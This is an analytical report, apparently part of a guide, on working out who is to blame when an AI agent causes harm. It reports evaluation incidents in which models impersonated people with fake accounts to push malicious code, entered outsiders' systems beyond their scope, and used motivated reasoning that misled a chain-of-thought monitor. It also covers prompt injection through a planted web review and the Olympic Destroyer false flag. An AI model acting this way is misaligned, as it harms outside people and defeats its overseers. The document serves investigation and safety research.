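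The laptop theft is also a different kind of problem, because no agent failed at its task. The job was to collect laptops, and Tom collected them. A method that looks for a faulty agent could go wrong in such cases, as one of Cai and colleagues' incidents shows. In MetaGPT, which divides programming work among agents, an attacker altered a specification that one agent had saved to disk, and the next agent read it and wrote the code it called for. Both agents did their jobs, but the attacker had changed the file between them. To find the change, an investigator has to compare what the first agent wrote with what the second one read.

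### Signs of a hijacked account or an altered tool

The same kind of comparison can expose interference that left no planted text in the transcript. If someone stole the contractor's access key, the provider may have records of sessions on the account that the contractor's own software never started. Other signs include a network address the contractor has never used, a system prompt that differs from the saved one, and a new key created shortly before the errand. None of these signs is conclusive. An unfamiliar address, for example, may mean that the contractor was working from a hotel. Matching records don't rule out interference either, because a thief who takes over the contractor's own server will leave them on both sides.

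If a tool has been altered, the model and the user's request may still look normal. Suppose Ines's agent asked the mailbox tool for the firm's collection codes and received three, but the messages on the mail server contain only two. Something between the server and the model added the third, so the investigator should compare the installed tool with the version its maker published. The investigator should also check the tool's description, because the model reads it and a changed description can redirect an agent as effectively as an email. If the tool fetched its code or description from someone else's server each time it ran, the version from the day of the errand may no longer exist.

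## Testing how much the model contributed

Ines asked for "everything that's ready", and the clinic's code was in a genuine email in the shared mailbox. If the investigator finds no planted text and no altered tool, the remaining possible causes are the model, which didn't check who owned the third laptop, and the contractor, who never told it to. The transcript only records what one model did in one set-up. To find out how much each mattered, the investigator has to change the model or the contractor's set-up, one at a time, and see what happens.

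### Changing one thing at a time

In a counterfactual test, the investigator first runs a different model in the same set-up, including the system prompt, mailbox, memory and tools. The investigator then runs the original model with one feature of the set-up changed. Each combination needs many runs because results vary between runs.

Here are some invented results for the laptop case, showing how many runs out of 20 ended with the agent sending for the clinic's laptop:

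| Model | Contractor's original instructions | With "Collect only our own laptops" added |
|---|---|---|
| The one the contractor used | 18 | 1 |
| Another company's | 3 | 0 |

Swapping the model cuts the number of times it sends for the laptop from 18 to 3, and adding the sentence cuts it from 18 to 1. Either change would probably have saved the laptop, so the large effect of swapping the model doesn't reduce the contractor's share of responsibility. If the second model had also sent for the laptop 18 times, that wouldn't rule out a flaw in the first, since both might have the same one. The result depends on which model the investigator picks for comparison, and the fairest choice is one the contractor could have used at the time.

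The test measures what the agent tends to do, which may differ from what it did during the incident. In one of the Anthropic incidents described below, a model stopped attacking a company after recognising its name. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. Someone who saw only the re-runs would have guessed wrongly about what the model did.

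### Methods and their weaknesses

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) used five methods to examine the company's own models. Two of them, resampling and simulated replicas, can serve as counterfactual tests, and the other three help interpret the results.

| Method | What the investigator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Reads what the model wrote before each action | The model may leave out some of what drove the action |
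| Follow-up questions | Stops the transcript at a chosen point and asks the model about its situation | The answers change with the wording of the question |
| Resampling with edited evidence | Changes something the model has read, then re-runs it from there | Earlier misconduct stays in the transcript and may encourage more; the edits and simulated replies may be unrealistic |
| Interpretability | Uses tools that put the model's internal activity into words | The tools can produce explanations that aren't true |
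| Simulated replicas | Builds similar tasks and runs several models on them | The model may recognise a test and behave differently |

Anthropic had other AI models sort most of the results, and its staff couldn't check them all, so it trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. A grader that is too strict will probably be too strict in both conditions, so the difference between them may still hold.

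### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached people outside it. The institute deployed the models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had developed.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute ran it 122 times, using seven models and two networks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

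Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub, and decided to put malicious code in a project there for the machine to download. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 bypassed GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted the code as a proposed change and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user.

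An outside developer opened some of the agent's other code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 responded by creating a second identity and using it to vouch for the change by email and endorse it in the public discussion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back. A maintainer refused the change, but the agent was still pressing for approval when it reached its text limit and the run ended. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

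The maintainer was a gatekeeper who would have seen one contributor supporting another, when a single agent was writing as both.

The institute's own choices helped make this possible. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. Some prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with these faulty prompts. The run with the fake identities also had a faulty prompt.

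OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But it didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet, and nobody had told them not to deceive people.

UK AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It adds that the faulty prompts can't fully explain it, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. No model could have reached the maintainer without internet access, but access alone doesn't explain the attack either, because agents with access stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs.

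### Nine runs in 43 against one in 35

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). This comparison is a rough version of the first half of the counterfactual test, which keeps the set-up the same and changes the model.

The difference could be luck. If we picked 43 of the 78 runs at random to stand for Mythos 5, the chance of getting at least nine of the 10 bad runs would be about 1.7% (a one-sided Fisher exact test). On its own, this would be fairly good evidence that the models differ.

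But the test assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. Suppose three of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only for this reason. Leaving them out gives 6 runs in 40 against 1 in 35, and the chance of a split at least that uneven rises to about 8%.

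The faulty prompts could also distort the comparison. If Mythos 5 received more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did, the institute caused part of the difference between the models.

### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published a study that replayed the attack without access to the real internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's experiments. When a transcript grows too long for a model to take in, the agent's software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. The researchers produced such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent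 was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the replies from GitHub and other services. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

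Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 are at least as informative for dividing up responsibility. An explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5 when 16 pieces of evidence had not, and the institute's original prompt contained no such warning about outsiders.

For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic replayed the same transcript from several points. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include a remark that real people could get hurt. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time. Editing the transcript to show that the model was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

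Information about real people made no difference to the institute's attack rate but a large difference to Anthropic's. Timing may explain this, because the institute started its replays when the agent was about to submit the code. Anthropic also found that such information had little effect once the attack was under way, and suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum".

The edits differed too. Adding a note to the model's reasoning that it might harm someone gives the model the conclusion along with the evidence. Anthropic's 13% therefore measures what Mythos 5 does after noting the danger, not how often it would note the danger unprompted.

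Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it by permitted means. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
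| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Agents in these simulations couldn't pick up accounts that other agents had left on GitHub. Mythos 5 still attacked about eight or nine times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same ratio as in the live runs. So luck and shared accounts are unlikely to explain the original difference, and Mythos 5 itself probably made the attack considerably more likely.

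GPT-5.5's zero might not hold where attacking is easier, because when the model held back, its chain of thought mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

### Anthropic's four earlier incidents

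On 30 July, five days before the institute's report, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its own models broke into real systems. It later found a fourth. All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tests in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data, and the same outside partner had built all of them. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. None of the prompts said which systems the models could attack. Anthropic describes the incidents as follows:

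- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials during the installation, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the most aggressive of four runs, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account.
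- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the machine, broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to outsiders, and eventually stopped when it recognised a real company.
- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information.

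Anthropic's re-runs show how much the set-up mattered in some of these cases. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Opus 4.7 was much less likely to act against the real company when told that access was not permitted. In re-runs with nothing changed, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference, because the model had already recognised that the company was real. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

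One extra sentence in the original prompt might not have prevented the attack. Anthropic tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, and 40% of the time when three turns separated the reminder from the action. Opus 4.7 found the real company about 1,800 actions into its run, so an instruction at the start might have had much less effect than the operator's note did.

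### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. On that account, a badly configured test was mainly at fault. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, or selectively interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that Claude's statements were not enough to justify such firm conclusions about its beliefs.

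Several experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript support the new account. In one, Anthropic showed each result that the model had received from its tools to a separate copy of the model with no other context. These copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as evidence of a real system for only 1% of its actions, and it treated them as part of a simulation for 72%.

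The contrast exaggerates the bias because the original model had read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, and the separate copies hadn't. A person told the same thing would also have had some reason to suspect a simulation, at least at first.

Anthropic avoided this problem in another experiment by going back to the moment before Mythos 5 committed itself to uploading the package and adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, whether it had seen signs of a real internet, signs of a fake one or neither. If believing it was in a simulation had caused the model to act, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

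Mythos 5 did give some weight to the truth. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the service was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. It seems to have needed near certainty to stop, which fits recklessness better than a deliberate attack on outsiders.

Anthropic's interpretability work is weaker evidence. One tool describes the model's internal activity in ordinary language. In 234 actions, the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but for 44 of them the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The tool can invent such descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

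The July account remains partly right. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the experiments showed that Mythos 5's actions, at least, can't be excused as an honest mistake.

### How far to trust a model's reasons

Anthropic's July mistake is easy to make because a chain of thought looks like evidence of guilt or innocence. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often contains no such evidence. Among runs in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model. If Ines's agent never mentioned the clinic in its chain of thought, that wouldn't show whether the model had missed the clinic's name or ignored it.

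When a model does give reasons, they may be bad. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Many human programmers also use AI assistants, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer was a human or an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. Every invalid argument they identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They regard this as evidence of "motivated reasoning". It is reasonable evidence, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have been more likely to overlook invalid arguments for that conclusion.

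Poor arguments can also mislead whoever is checking the transcript. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads chains of thought for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Questioning the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it didn't. But it may have conceded only because the second question strongly suggested that answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note, so its answers also depended on who it had been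 told would read them.

The chain of thought is still indispensable, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident without it. In practice, Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For attribution, it seems better to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If Ines's agent wrote that the third laptop must belong to the firm, the investigator can put the clinic's name in the email's subject line and run the agent again. If it still sends Tom for all three laptops, its stated reason probably wasn't why it sent him for the third.

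### Why newer models behaved better

Replacing Mythos 5 with a newer Anthropic model greatly reduced the attacks in both October studies. In Anthropic's replays, models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack 0% to 13% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggests better alignment training may be part of the reason. In September, it reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

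Järviniemi and colleagues are not convinced that training explains the drop. Newer Anthropic models more often reasoned that they might be in an alignment test, and this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested. The institute's experiments can't separate these explanations, and Anthropic's training result doesn't rule out the second for the October replays.

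A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no real victim, which could push the results the other way. In Anthropic's September replicas, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The two organisations' simulations also produced very different rates for the same models. In its capture-the-flag replica, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The institute's rates for attempted delivery were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for Mythos 5. The simulations used different scenarios and measured slightly different behaviour, so neither set of figures is a general rate of misconduct. But Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both, and an investigator can rely on that ranking more than on any of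 the percentages.

Even the ranking of models can change with the situation. When Anthropic replayed a single turn from just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time. But Opus 5 almost always went ahead from the point in the internal research model's transcript where that model began on the neighbouring systems. A comparison therefore needs to use the situation in which the harm happened, since a model's general reputation may not apply there.

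### When the investigator has a stake in the answer

Anthropic sells the models it was examining. Between its July and September accounts, it shifted some of the blame from the test set-up to its own models. The later finding went against the company's interest, so it deserves some extra weight. Anthropic's conclusions in its own favour need more scrutiny, especially the claims that newer models behave better and that its normal safeguards would have caught the attack. Anthropic also chose which experiments to run, and outsiders can't repeat the interpretability work without access to the models' internals.

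UK AISI also has a conflict of interest, because it deployed the agents. Attributing more of the harm to Mythos 5 leaves less to attribute to the institute's prompts and internet settings. The institute's October study covers only alignment, so it naturally focuses more on the model than on the institute. The August report discussed the institute's own mistakes more openly.

The developer and the deployer could each have gained by blaming the other, so their agreement about Mythos 5 is stronger evidence than either's account alone. Their conclusions are not independent, though, because they shared and discussed their findings while they worked.

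Some commentators suspect that developers emphasise "rogue" AI to escape accountability for the harm their products do. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports this suspicion and Bruce Schneier's reply that there is no conspiracy and that he doesn't think the companies set their models up to fail.

An outside examiner with full access would help more than guesses about motives. In September, Anthropic announced that METR, the evaluator that studied the Hugging Face attack, had agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR would receive transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. In October, UK AISI said it was also giving METR transcripts and access for an independent review.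 Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident so that others can check its reading of that case.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's planned review, Anthropic found a set that its original search had missed. The January incident was in that set. Anthropic then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases as serious as the four.

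## Checking for planted evidence and weighing the explanations

Suppose the investigator now finds planted text that the first search missed. Before hiring Tom, the agent had read a page of customer reviews of the repair shop. One review contained hidden text telling AI agents to add the clinic's collection code to their errands. When the investigator re-runs the agent without that page, the agent sends for the firm's two laptops and leaves the third. Anyone can post a review, so although this looks like the work of an outside adversary, Ines could have planted the text herself. If she wanted the clinic's records, she had a good reason to put the order in a review instead of typing it to the agent.

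A false flag is evidence planted to make an act look like another party's work. Security analysts have dealt with false flags for years, and one of the most thoroughly documented was part of an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, around the time of the Winter Olympics opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer wiped files and disabled thousands of computers supporting the Games. The Olympic website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and reporters lost their wireless connection. The attack also stopped the ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort, according to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*.

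By the end of the month, security companies had published clues that pointed to three countries. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reviewed them:

| Suspect | Clue | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus (North Korea) | The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Lazarus had used evtchk.bat in an attack on a bank in Bangladesh | A security company had already published the Lazarus file names |
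| Lazarus | Both groups' malware wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | The same company had published the routine |
| APT3 (China) | 18.5% of the code matched an APT3 tool for stealing passwords | That tool is based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| APT10 (China) | The malware created encryption keys with a function that analysts had seen only in APT10's tools | Anyone with a copy of those tools could reuse the function |
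| The makers of NotPetya (Russia) | The malware spread in similar ways and contained pieces of a known Windows exploit | The exploit was public, and the malware never used those pieces |

The unused pieces may have been leftovers, but Talos thinks the attackers probably put them there to mislead analysts. Microsoft's security team announced it had found a related exploit in the malware, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. As early as 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that such a mixture of borrowed code might be a sign of a false flag.

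### How Kaspersky exposed a forged file header

The best clue against North Korea came from Kaspersky, a security company based in Moscow. When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's standard tools, the last tool writes a "Rich header" near the start of the file. The header lists the tools that made the program, their build numbers and how many pieces each tool contributed. Microsoft has never documented it, and few people look at it. Analysts can sometimes use it as a fingerprint, because programs made by the same group may have the same header.

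Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that destroyed files, had a header identical to one in a Lazarus file. Kaspersky found that header in no other file in its collection, clean or malicious.

Some of its researchers were still doubtful, because other details didn't fit Lazarus. Lazarus protected its files with passwords of 30 characters or more, whereas Olympic Destroyer's password was "123". The North Korean leader's own sister was also a guest at the opening ceremony. So Kaspersky compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe:

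1. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools, and three C++ source files. This was an accurate description of the Lazarus file.
2. The wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. It also contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
3. Kaspersky built a nearly identical program with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header, with no trace of Visual Studio 6.

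Someone had therefore copied the header from a Lazarus file. Anyone who has the two files can repeat this check, so the finding doesn't depend much on trusting a Russian company to clear North Korea.

Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper, which somebody in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. This version had a genuine header and lacked the first version's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down. Its internal timestamp was 10:42, more than an hour and a half after the attack on the resort's hotels. Kaspersky infers that the attackers built this version in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

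### From clearing one suspect to naming another

The forged header showed that someone wanted analysts to blame Lazarus, but it didn't show who. A Kaspersky researcher said the company was 100% confident that Lazarus was not responsible, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*. That claim was too strong, because Kaspersky acknowledged in its own report that Lazarus might have planted a flawed imitation of itself so that analysts would find the flaw and clear Lazarus. Kaspersky thought this unlikely, since an attacker can't predict how skilled the analysts will be.

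Kaspersky's attempt to trace the attackers' server led through five countries. The server was in Argentina, and a Bulgarian company had resold it to someone who connected from Norway through a service that hides its customers' locations. A related web domain had a Swedish address and phone number, and the email address behind it led to a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. Kaspersky noted that the attackers' choice of services resembled the habits of Sofacy, a Russian group also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, but added that someone might be framing Sofacy.

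The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (October 2020) announced charges against officers in Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Analysts call this unit Sandworm and distinguish it from Sofacy. The announcement notes that the charges are only accusations. If they are right, Kaspersky's tentative guess identified the wrong group within the right agency.

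According to the US Department of Justice indictment, the officers spent the months before the attack studying Lazarus's malware so that they could imitate it. The indictment names the two officers who helped write Olympic Destroyer, and states that the attackers logged in to a server in Moscow shortly after the attack to look for news of the damage. Nobody could have learned these things from the malware alone. The indictment also states that the attackers released the wiper inside an IT company's network at 7:42 p.m. Korean time (10:42 GMT). The timestamp in Kaspersky's second sample matches to the minute, so it is more likely to be real, unless prosecutors took the time from the file.

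The indictment is less consistent about the motive. It presents the campaign as a response to the International Olympic Committee's suspension of Russia on 5 December 2017, but it dates the first preparations for phishing emails to early November and those for the malware attack to 4 December. Russia already had a grievance by then, because the doping investigations had been going on for more than a year, so the dates cast more doubt on the suspension as the trigger than on the motive.

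### Clues that a rival could cheaply fake

A clue counts for little if a rival could easily fake it, because its weight depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Lazarus would reuse one of its old file names, and a 40% chance that a rival imitating Lazarus would pick the same name. Finding the name then favours Lazarus over that rival by only 5 to 4. If imitation were harder, the second figure would be much lower and the clue would count for more.

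The 2015 sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5Monde is a simpler example. The attackers called themselves the CyberCaliphate, and according to Tech Monitor, people originally portrayed the breach as an Islamic State operation. The attackers' claim was hardly evidence, because anyone can claim to belong to a terrorist group. In *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry blamed the GRU, which it said had used APT28.

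The header in Olympic Destroyer seemed like better evidence than a name because so few people knew about it, but anyone who did know could easily copy it. Making the rest of the file match the header would have taken more work. Investigators can therefore often catch a forgery by checking other details that a careful forger would have needed to change.

The same reasoning applies to the evidence that an AI agent leaves behind:

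| Evidence | Who could fake it | Effort | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, such as a name and a manner of writing | Anyone who can write a prompt or a post | Minutes | The account behind the persona |
| Language, including typical mistakes | Anyone with a language model | Seconds | Very little, so it deserves almost no weight |
| System prompt or instruction file | The deployer, and sometimes the agent | Minutes | The provider's copy of what the model received |
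| Log held by the deployer | The deployer | Minutes, unless an outsider holds its fingerprints | The provider's log and the marketplace's records |
| Provider's log | A member of the provider's staff, or someone using a stolen key | High to alter | Sign-in and billing records |
| Payment record | Someone with a stolen card, or a friend willing to lend one | Moderate | The card issuer's records and the cardholder's account |

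If the contractor hands over a system prompt that says "Collect only our own laptops", that sentence may have been added after the errand. Investigators can find out by comparing the prompt with the provider's copy from the day of the errand.

Provider logs are hard to alter, but a person can make them misleading by staging the events they record. Ines could post the review under a false name, then ask her agent for "everything that's ready". The provider would accurately record a harmless request, a poisoned web page and an agent that followed it. This is the best false flag available to a user, and in this case it would require only one review.

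TrendAI's *Threat attribution framework* recommends looking for agreement among several kinds of evidence, because any attacker can reuse someone else's servers, malware or bait. Agreement helps when each kind is hard to fake separately. But the Olympic Destroyer malware contained several clues that pointed to North Korea, and the same people had apparently planted them together.

### People who blame an agent and people who pose as one

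A person can commit a harmful act by hand and blame an agent for it. A person can also pose as an agent, perhaps for attention or to make the act look like nobody's decision. In the Matplotlib case, Scott Shambaugh considered both possibilities but thought it more likely that the agent had acted without direction.

Some of his evidence, such as the difference in style between the attack and the deployer's own post, was easy to fake. A person who wants to pose as an agent can ask a chatbot to write the attack and can misspell words in their own post. The agent's regular activity through day and night would have been harder to fake, though a scheduled script could produce it.

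The model provider's record of the session before the attack would be much better evidence. If it showed the model generating the post, a person probably didn't write it by hand. If it also contained an order to attack Shambaugh, the deployer's denial would no longer be credible. Finding no order would help the deployer less, because the deployer could have put the order in a file or web page that the agent read.

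A person's words can also appear in a transcript as the agent's own. In the TaskRabbit test, for example, a researcher wrote a hint into the model's reasoning. A dishonest deployer could insert "I will take the clinic's laptop too" into an agent's reasoning to make the model look responsible. The provider could check whether its model produced that sentence.

### Comparing the explanations side by side

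People tend to settle on a suspect and then collect evidence against them. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a method to counter this habit, known as analysis of competing hypotheses. In outline, an analyst:

1. lists every plausible explanation, including deception;
2. lists the evidence, including things that one would expect to find but that are missing;
3. takes each piece of evidence in turn and judges how well it fits every explanation;
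4. sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well;
5. ranks the explanations by how much evidence counts against each, because a false explanation can have plenty of support;
6. checks whether the ranking depends on one or two items that could be wrong or forged;
7. states what future evidence would change the ranking.

Here is how the method might have applied to Olympic Destroyer after Kaspersky had examined the header:

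| Evidence | Lazarus | A rival imitating Lazarus |
|---|---|---|
| File name and wiping routine resemble Lazarus's | Fits | Fits |
| Attackers worked mostly outside Korean office hours | Fits | Fits |
| Header matches a Lazarus file | Fits | Fits |
| Header contradicts the program it describes | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Password is "123" | Fits poorly | Fits |
| The North Korean leader's sister attended the ceremony | Fits poorly | Fits |

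The table shows that a rival explanation could account for all three items in favour of Lazarus, including the perfect match. An analyst who looked only for supporting evidence could have missed this. The hours when the attackers were active don't help identify them either, because they may have been avoiding notice or living in another time zone.

The evidence against Lazarus being responsible varies in strength. The contradictory header is physical evidence of forgery, while the sister's visit is an argument about what a government would want. The table also has no column for Lazarus deliberately imitating itself badly, and adding one would change the "fits poorly" entries for the header and the password to "fits". Any evidence can fit a sufficiently cunning suspect, so the analyst also has to judge how likely such cunning was in the first place. The analyst can include that judgement in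 a probability calculation but not in the table.

### Terms for likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have rules for reporting such judgements. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies. It requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and to identify what new evidence would change their likelihood. It also fixes the meaning of the words they use for likelihood:

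| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive doesn't apply to purely law-enforcement information, so police investigating the laptop theft needn't follow it, but the table could still help them. Dhami (2018) notes that analysts usually express uncertainty in words. Misunderstandings can then accumulate when one agency builds on another's report.

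Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how well supported a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the soundness of the reasoning. Someone handed an unfamiliar coin might put the chance of heads at 50% with low confidence, then give the same estimate with high confidence after a thousand tosses.

To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In the laptop case, an investigator might write: "An outsider probably planted the review. Our confidence in this is low because we have not seen the review site's records." Britain does not follow the American rule. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) stated with "high confidence" that the GRU unit had "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out Olympic Destroyer and other attacks.

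The directive doesn't define the levels of confidence. In *Confidence assessment*, the security company Sophos says high confidence requires consistent reporting from several sources, few gaps and a low potential for deception. By that standard, nobody should have high confidence about the laptop theft as long as Ines might have written the review.

### The laptop case in numbers

The investigator can combine all this using Bayes' rule. They first assign each explanation a prior, which is its probability before seeing the evidence. For each piece of evidence, they then estimate its likelihood under every explanation, or how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. They multiply each explanation's prior by its likelihoods to get a score, then divide each score by the sum of the scores to get the new probabilities.

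The calculation works only if exactly one of the explanations is true, so the explanations here cover only where the plan to take the clinic's laptop came from. The four possible sources are the user (Ines), careless instructions from the deployer (the contractor), the model's own overreach and an outside adversary. All the numbers are invented.

| | User | Deployer | Model | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
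| Prior | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The logs contain no harmful request | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A web page contains a matching instruction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| The harm vanishes in re-runs without the page | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

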